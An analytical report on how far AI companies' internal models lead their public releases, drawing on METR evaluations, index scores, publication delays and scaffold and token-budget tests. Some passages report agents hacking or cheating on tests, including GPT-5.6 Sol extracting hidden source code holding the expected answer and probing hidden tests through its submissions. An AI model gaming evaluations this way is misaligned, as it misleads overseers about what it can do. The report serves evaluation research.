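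Of these two proposals, keeping new models inside the company would lengthen the lead, because the frontier would advance without new public releases. The lead would shrink if companies stopped training, since public releases would have time to catch up. The companies' replies to Mills don't make clear which is more likely. OpenAI's spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, which would have delayed its staff's access too.

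Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had pulled a planned release and that GPT-6.1 would probably be late. This fits the account that Mills's sources gave, but one postponement does not establish a trend.

Field and colleagues held their interviews earlier, in August and September 2025, and asked specifically about models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company, or that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the full ones.

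The most common reason people gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a public model would help competitors. In six, researchers mentioned the danger of others copying or misusing it. In ten interviews, people cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to expect public release. The founder of a start-up argued that secrecy is less likely than people think, because the companies have to raise roughly another $20 billion every year and must show growing sales to do it. In seven interviews, people said governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

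These numbers are a rough guide to opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, several of whom they found through papers on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. They used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers into categories. A larger number, 17 of the 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves. That prediction is broader and vaguer, so it doesn't mean that 17 people expected research-capable models to stay secret.

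Events since then fit the mixed answers best, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released models while withholding some of the models' abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that coding agents appeared to be meaningfully speeding up its research. It began selling Astra the same week, although Sottiaux thought that having exclusive use of the model was a great advantage. Anthropic sold Fable 5 but added a classifier to keep customers from using it to build frontier models.

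The companies' frequent releases also reflect the commercial pressure to release. Between Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April and Astra's launch on 3 September, Anthropic released at least five other models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each could have been in internal use for months beforehand, so frequent releases don't prove that the lead is short, but they are evidence against the idea that Anthropic had begun to withdraw from the public market. Anthropic has since become a listed company, and some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which would mean releasing too much rather than too little.

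The dated cases don't show that the lead of internal models over public ones is growing. GPT-4's lead was up to six months. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally three and a half months before it released Fable 5, even though it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. METR's 2025 projection for OpenAI's models allowed for 60 days of internal use, which is between the 42 days that Anthropic's partners waited and the 105 days that the public waited. But two cases from different companies, three years apart, are too few to establish a trend.

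The shorter lead still left public models about as far behind the frontier in task horizon. When horizons double every 7 months, as they did over the period that includes GPT-4, a six-month lead makes the frontier's horizon 1.8 times the public one. If they double every 3.6 months, a lead of three and a half months makes it about twice as long. Companies would have had to cut the lead roughly in half to keep the ratio at its 2023 level.

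The record of released models is also biased towards short leads, because it omits models that staff have used for months but the public still doesn't have. If companies began to keep their best models for themselves, as Patel predicts, the leads of the models they did release could stay at a month or two while the frontier moved further ahead of them.

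## What evaluators found when they tested unreleased models

Release dates show how long the public waits for a model, but measuring how much better a company's internal models are in the meantime requires test results for models the public can't use. METR obtained this kind of evidence twice in 2026, from four companies in February and March and from Anthropic alone between August and October.

### Four companies in early 2026

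METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own, without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used them and the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, so METR may have seen it about six weeks before the public heard of it.

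Outside evaluators usually test one model around the time of its release. METR chose test dates that didn't depend on any release, so it could include models that a company had no plans to sell.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes how agents performed on six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When success was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must re-create a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents managed this for programs that would take people weeks. They did much worse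 on challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

The longest horizon anyone had measured by early March was about 12 hours, far shorter than projects that take weeks. Most of that difference probably isn't due to the models being internal. An agent can finish some week-long projects without having a week-long horizon. METR also drew on tests of public models, and it chose examples from the kinds of work that suit agents best. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, METR found that the agent had hacked the test or cheated in some other way.

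METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended and 92 days after it began. METR had seen the companies' best models, but readers had to wait two to three months for its findings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the frontier's horizon grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in that time. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the public knew about that model before METR published. Access to internal models lets evaluators avoid waiting for a release, but testing, negotiating and writing can take up much of the time saved.

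The companies' terms also limited what the report could reveal about the gap. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information could appear in public. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They could also leave the project at any point before approving that information, and METR would not have disclosed it. A company with models far ahead of its public ones could have left to keep that private. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, so each company's lead is hard to work out separately.

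### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second investigation, which produced numerical results, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

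Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. METR analysed benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied for its internal models, so the comparison of internal and public models depends mostly on the company's own measurements.

Those measurements are scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. METR plotted Anthropic's public models and several internal snapshots on one chart, placing each snapshot at the date when most employees gained access to it. That date is very close to the start of the internal lead.

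Anthropic's scores rose by 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by 29 points a year since, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

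Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Including internal models changed the estimate somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 times. He argues that the internal scores rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which someone could still defend using only the public models. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways and reached the more mixed conclusion that a jump at Mythos fits the scores quite well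 if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep.

Part of the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 could come from how the models are dated. The first internal snapshot on the chart seems to be an early version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026. If the earlier points are all public models plotted at their release dates, the series switches from dating models at release to dating them before release, which would make recent progress look steeper than it was. The effect can't be large if the internal models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9.

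### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

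The redactions weaken the public case about what caused the acceleration more than the case about the gap between internal and public models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that METR's reasons are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version. The AECI scores are public, and readers can see the gap on the chart. Readers can't see the forecasts for a future model that Anthropic gave METR, which might have shown how much further ahead the company expected to be by the winter.

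Some of METR's published findings were already months old when they appeared. Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, and METR reviewed a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of progress. That judgment became public on 5 November, 113 days after the assessment date. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would have roughly doubled in that time.

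### The gap in index points

The best calculation of the gap, in Brinton's essay *If it's not safe for the public* (24 November 2026), uses METR's chart. It compares the best internal and public scores for each day from late February, when the early version of Mythos Preview appeared, to late September, when a model labelled Model 4 appeared. The average difference was about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 if the calculation allows for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.

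The gap was much smaller for two internal snapshots, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, which scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates on the chart. dprkay, who noticed the shared dates, took them to mean that each pair came from the same base model at different stages of later training.

Both figures can be right, because the gap is usually smallest just after a release and grows when staff get a new model. If the gap had been 1.7 points every day after Fable 5's release on 9 June, it would have had to average more than 8 points between late February and that release to give a seven-month average of 5. The real difference between spring and summer was probably smaller, since 1.7 is the gap on days when the public had just received a model. Even so, much of Brinton's average probably comes from the months when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview and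 the public did not.

### Converting points into months

An index point has no fixed length in time, so the conversion needs a growth rate. If the gap is $G$ points and scores rise by $R$ points a year, the gap in months is

$$m = 12 \times \frac{G}{R}$$

At a rate of 29 points a year, the average gap of 5 points equals 2.1 months, or 63 days. Allowing for Fable 5's withdrawal, the average gap is 5.4 points, or 2.2 months, which is only about five days longer. dprkay's smaller gaps come to about three weeks at the same rate.

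Averaging the gap over days is a reasonable way to estimate the internal lead, even though models arrive in steps. Suppose a company gives its staff a model five points better every two months, and releases each one to the public three months later. Staff are one model ahead of the public half the time and two models ahead the other half, so the average gap is 7.5 points. The company gains 30 points a year, so 7.5 points equals three months of progress, which is the true lead. Seven months of real releases are too few for the steps to even out completely, but the average is still much better evidence than the gap on any single day.

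The growth rate is the less certain part of this conversion. The table repeats the conversion for several of the ratios above, multiplying each by the older rate of 15 points a year, except for METR's main estimate, where it uses the reported 29 points.

| Assumption about recent growth | Points a year | Months for 5 points | Months for 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the older rate | 15 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
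| 1.1 times, the lowest alternative analysis | 16.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 1.4 times, with all developers' models | 21 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 times, bottom of the confidence interval | 22.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.7 times, Anthropic's earlier estimate | 25.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 times, METR's main estimate | 29 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2.8 times, top of the confidence interval | 42 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Across METR's confidence interval, a 5-point gap equals 1.4 to 2.7 months. It reaches four months only if Anthropic's progress never sped up. Even someone who doubts the exact size of the acceleration wouldn't naturally choose the older rate, because the whole period Brinton measured came after October 2025. Two months before late February is late December, when the newer rate already applied.

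The all-developer ratio of 1.4 doesn't necessarily mean a longer lead either. A ratio can be low because recent progress was slower than METR's main estimate or because earlier progress was faster. If the older rate was about 21 points a year and the newer one is still 29, the ratio is 1.4 and the lead is still 2.1 months. The lead rises to 2.9 months only if the older rate was 15 and the newer one is 21.

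The conversion also doesn't depend on why progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the ordinary ECI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup, which most people attribute to AI helping with research, shouldn't be the result of the same improvement in training, arriving later. Under either explanation, the recent slope is the one to use for 2026.

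The cause matters for later dates. If Anthropic has made a one-off change and its progress is now steady, a 5-point gap will continue to represent about two months. If AI keeps speeding up the research, scores will rise faster and the same gap will represent less time. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A jump at Mythos would be a bigger problem for the conversion, because the formula spreads progress evenly over the year. If several points arrived at once in February, an average rate would make them look like a few months of ordinary progress, even though nobody could have had half the improvement halfway through those months. For that period, the more useful figure is the roughly three and a half months between Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5.

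The average gap of about two months is close to the 60 days METR had assumed for OpenAI's models in 2025, but that assumption was for a different company, and the agreement may be partly luck.

### From the index to a task horizon

If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a lead of 2.1 months makes the frontier's horizon about 1.5 times the public one. The confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7. The older rate of 15 points a year would give a four-month lead and a factor of 2.2. The best public horizon in METR's November update was 27 hours. An internal model with the average lead would have a horizon of about 40 hours, if the gap in the autumn was the same as over the previous seven months.

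That calculation assumes that Anthropic's index and the industry's task horizon move together. If the index rises 29 points a year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to 8.7 points. Each doubling probably corresponded to fewer points earlier. METR's January estimate of a 4.3-month doubling time covers models since 2023, and Anthropic's index rose by 15 points a year for much of that period, which gives 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a 5-point gap equals 0.93 doublings, or a factor of 1.9. Neither conversion is exact, because the two trends cover different companies and dates. Even if the gap is exactly 5 points, the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.9.

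An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly all the questions right. The difference between two strong models then depends on the few tests that are still hard, which are mostly tasks with clear answers. If one model is 5 points ahead, the combined score can't show whether its lead is larger or smaller on long software projects than on shorter questions.

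Staff may also get more out of a model than its score suggests. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that AI companies give their own agents vastly more computing power than customers can use, and so can do more even with the same model. AECI compares one model with another, so this advantage wouldn't appear in Brinton's gap.

### Other companies and earlier versions

METR's chart covers only Anthropic's models, but the frontier is the best model at any company. The true gap was larger on any day when OpenAI or Google had a stronger internal model than Anthropic, and smaller on any day when another company was selling a better model than Anthropic's best public one. OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than Astra in September, but it gave no score that could be used in the calculation.

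Anthropic's growth rate is a poor guide to how much time a point represents at OpenAI. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's scores are now rising faster than OpenAI's, which allowed Anthropic to catch up with the frontier. If so, OpenAI would take longer to cover the same gap in points. A company that gains 29 points a year covers 5 points in 2.1 months, while one that gains 20 takes three months.

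Dating the snapshots by when most employees could use them also leaves out earlier use by the people who train and test each model, sometimes under restrictions. Counting that use wouldn't change the internal lead, but it would put the frontier further ahead of public models. If a small team has each model for a month before most of the staff do, a two-month internal lead means the most capable model in existence is three months ahead of the public one. The safety checks that companies added before internal use in 2026 would lengthen the period when only the small team has the model.

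## From public release to a published estimate

Part of the publication delay comes from the evaluation, which takes at least one to two weeks. METR describes the steps on the page where it posts its estimates.

### The steps of an evaluation

Staff first get the model running and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they have to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because METR's tasks are private.

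They then try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures caused by the setup. The scaffold may be general-purpose or a developer's own coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the choice can change the result. They estimate the horizon from a separate, larger test set so that they don't tune the scaffold on the tasks they score.

METR runs the agent six times on each task in the test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Each run has limits on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The runs should take about a day, but in practice the software that manages them breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff have to restart some runs.

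METR then looks for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a bug in the test, and checks whether the agent had enough tokens. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and settle the scores before METR fits the curve. The runs themselves could finish in a day, so most of the one to two weeks must go on setup, repairs and review, which more computing power would not shorten much.

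METR publishes an estimate only when the model is public and METR is confident in the number. It may therefore have to hold a finished estimate until the model's release, and it can hold a doubtful one indefinitely. When METR can't test every model, it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously.

### Delays since early 2025

The table compares the dates in METR's log of updates with the developers' release dates, for models that METR appears to have tested after release. It leaves out the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR added in June 2025, because the log doesn't fully identify the versions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table uses 19 March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues published its horizon, instead of the log's date of 4 April.

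| Model (developer) | Public release | Horizon published | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 19 March 2025 | 23 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
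| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
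| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

The median delay is 15 days, and the range is 1 to 77. The three one-day delays are doubtful because METR can't complete an evaluation in a day. Either it had those models before release or the dates are wrong. METR opened the log on 6 February 2026, so it must have filled in the older entries afterwards. At least one is slightly wrong, since the log lists GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released it. Without the three one-day entries, the median is 24 days.

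Delays have been longer recently, with a median of 36 days for the seven models released since mid-November 2025. Two of the three longest delays, for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, ended within a week of 29 January 2026, when METR introduced its 228-task suite. METR may have held those estimates until the new suite was ready.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.1 in 15 days and 1.3 in 36 days. For a model that METR tests, the publication delay therefore usually adds less to the lag than the internal lead of about two months does.

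### Models tested before release

A developer can remove most of this delay by giving METR early access. The next table covers five cases in which METR tested a model, or must have tested it, before release.

| Model | Public release | METR's publication | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
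| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, selected customers only | 8 May 2026 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 | No reliable estimate |

The first three reports appeared on the day OpenAI released the models. METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, by the time customers could use it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. But a partnership doesn't guarantee a prompt report. The one on Claude 3.7 came 39 days after the model's release.

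METR (2026) had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and published its report while the model was still in preview, 13 days before the launch date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The report contained no usable time-horizon estimate. METR had caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

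The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

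Early access also gives the developer some control over what METR can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the Sol report because METR had received confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, but METR did not add it to its chart until 8 May, with the label "early". On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the relationship between other models' benchmark scores and their METR horizons to predict a horizon of about 16 hours.

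METR listed Mythos Preview between 38 and 68 days after testing it, depending on when in March it ran the test. The rule that a model must be public can explain only the delay before 7 April, and if METR began the evaluation at the end of March, it could have finished by mid-April. METR may have spent the rest of the time deciding whether it trusted the estimate. It posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the day it listed the model.

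### Releases without an estimate

The chart seems to have gained no frontier model for more than six months after that. Archived copies of METR's page from 13 August and 2 September 2026 have no log entry later than 8 May. METR's *Notes*, where it posts smaller research updates, had no title announcing a new horizon between May and mid-November. METR's 22 September report on Claude Opus 5.5 may have included a horizon. If it didn't, the next public estimates for frontier models came from Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November.

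In both archived copies, METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon estimate. The list omitted Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, all of which had been released by then. By 2 September, Fable 5 had been out for 85 days without an estimate, longer than the longest delay in the first table. The median delay of 15 days includes only models with published estimates, so METR could skip every other release without raising it.

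The frontier kept moving during those months. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch AI's capability index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. An evaluator with time to test only one of these two might therefore have chosen Astra for its higher overall score, even though Fable 5.1 was stronger at software engineering, the kind of work that METR's horizons mostly measure.

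*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update included Astra. If that update contained Astra's first published horizon, the estimate came 78 days after the model's launch, one day more than the longest delay in the table.

### The age of the newest estimate

Since an estimate keeps ageing until a newer one replaces it, its average age also depends on how often the evaluator publishes. Suppose an evaluator publishes a new leading estimate every $T$ months, each one $d$ months after the model's release. The time an estimate has been on the chart rises steadily from zero to $T$ and then returns to zero, so it averages $T/2$. Measured from the model's release,

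$$\text{average age} = d + \frac{T}{2}$$

If an evaluator publishes every four months with a one-month delay, its best estimate on an average day describes a model that came out three months earlier.

METR's intervals in 2026 were very uneven. The next table shows which model had the longest published horizon at each point from 19 December 2025 to 20 November 2026. It assumes that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which METR added in April, did not beat Opus 4.6. If GPT-5.4 did beat it, the average age calculated below would be about two days lower.

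| Model with the longest published horizon | Period | Length in days | Days since release, from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December to 4 February | 47 | 25 to 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February to 20 February | 16 | 55 to 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February to 8 May | 77 | 15 to 92 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May to 20 November | 196 | 31 to 227 |

The average interval is 84 days, and half of that is 42. But 42 days is too low as an average over the year, because more days fall in the long intervals than in the short ones. An interval of $T_i$ days has an average wait of $T_i/2$ and lasts $T_i$ days, so it adds $T_i^2/2$ to the total. Dividing by the number of days gives

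$$\text{average time on the chart} = \frac{\sum T_i^2}{2\sum T_i}$$

The result for these four intervals is 70 days. The publication delay, weighted the same way, adds 28 days. So on an average day in this period, the best published horizon described a model released about 97 days (3.2 months) earlier. If the report on Opus 5.5 did contain a new leading horizon, and the model came out the same day as the report, the average falls to 68 days.

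Publishing the same estimates sooner would have lowered the average age only slightly. If METR had published all four of these horizons on the day the models came out, but still published nothing more until 20 November, the average age would have fallen from 97 days to 87. One extra estimate in the summer would have lowered it further. If METR had published a higher horizon for Fable 5 on 15 July, 36 days after its release, and every other date had stayed the same, the average age would have been 73 days.

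METR probably couldn't have produced that estimate, however quickly it worked. Fable 5 was slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, which had already reached the limit of what METR could measure. To produce the estimate in the summer, METR would have needed the longer tasks it introduced in November.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, an average age of 3.2 months puts the best public model's horizon at typically about 1.9 times the longest published one. By 19 November, with Mythos Preview still the newest leader on the chart, the same formula gives a factor of more than four, which is probably too high. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, a doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 38 hours by August, but the longest horizon in the November update was 27 hours. METR measured that horizon on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that progress slowed. But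 because of the discrepancy, the age of the published estimate in days is more certain than the gap in hours between it and the best public model's horizon.

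## Better performance found after the evaluation

A horizon published on the day a model is released can still be too low, because people may later find ways to get better performance from the model. Without changing its weights, they may write a better scaffold, give it a larger budget, let it try more than once or have several copies work together. They may also train it a little further.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such improvements more than a year before METR introduced the task horizon. It compared them by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed for training to get the same benefit. For most of the techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. The survey included no new experiments, and developers have since built several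 of these techniques into their models, so the gains it reported are a poor guide to how much an evaluator misses now.

### Better scaffolds

An evaluator can try only scaffolds that exist at the time of the test. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, and some readers suspect that the AI companies' own coding tools would give longer horizons.

METR (2026) tested this in February with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice at each step, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

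To allow for chance, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamplings of its data. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of them, practically a tie. Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had shown no major improvement either.

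OpenAI's Codex tool did even worse with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated a horizon of under an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. Programmers usually check on a coding tool while it works, but METR's agents have to work alone. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to make further changes, though no user was there to reply.

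METR's versions of the companies' tools were rough, and it thought small changes, such as instructions not to give up early, might improve them moderately. A better scaffold could therefore exist, but the comparison makes it unlikely that programmers using Claude Code or Codex were getting much longer horizons from these models than METR had published.

In its log of updates up to May 2026, METR does not report raising any model's horizon because someone had found a better way to run the model. The January 2026 revisions came mainly from new tasks and random variation between runs, and METR attributed only a small share to its new testing software. The lack of such increases is weak evidence that later gains are rare, because METR would have to retest an old model to record one.

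### Larger budgets

An agent with more tokens can explore further, check its work and recover from mistakes. An evaluator with enough time and money can raise the token limit in the original test, so this gain is often available from the start.

In METR's tests, extra tokens made little difference. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens per attempt, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million tokens, and METR found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

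The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found much larger gains on cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the frontier's 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks required more than 10 million tokens. With fewer than 30 million, no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

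AISI knows that its lower token limit understates what models can do, but says that without it, success rates on this set of tasks are too high to calculate a horizon. Cost is a smaller obstacle. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, the average run under a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, the roughly 1,000 runs in one METR evaluation would cost about $10,000.

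McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold and much larger budgets than usual. The table shows how much the models gained beyond the upper end of the budgets other evaluators typically use. Because the budget increases differed so much, the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase.

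| Benchmark | Token limit raised from | To | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 9.3 | 5 |
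| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that software engineering benchmarks show little room for improvement beyond typical token budgets. That is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but on TerminalBench the gain is small mainly because the token limit rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. The estimated gain of 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens is rough, but it suggests that some software tasks benefit from extra tokens almost as much as advanced mathematics does.

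Task length may explain part of the difference between METR's results and AISI's. Combining 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 of its own, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly as a power of the time $t$ that a person needs:

$$\text{tokens} \propto t^{a}, \qquad 0.7 \le a \le 1.0$$

A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A 27-hour task takes 10 to 27 times as many tokens as an hour-long one, so it probably needs tens of millions. A limit of 8 million could be ample for Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours, but far too low for a model with a 27-hour horizon. METR's finding that extra tokens hardly matter may therefore not apply to the models of late 2026.

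Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) points out that a score reported at that plateau is not well defined if performance never levels off. On MirrorCode, where agents rebuild whole programs, AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

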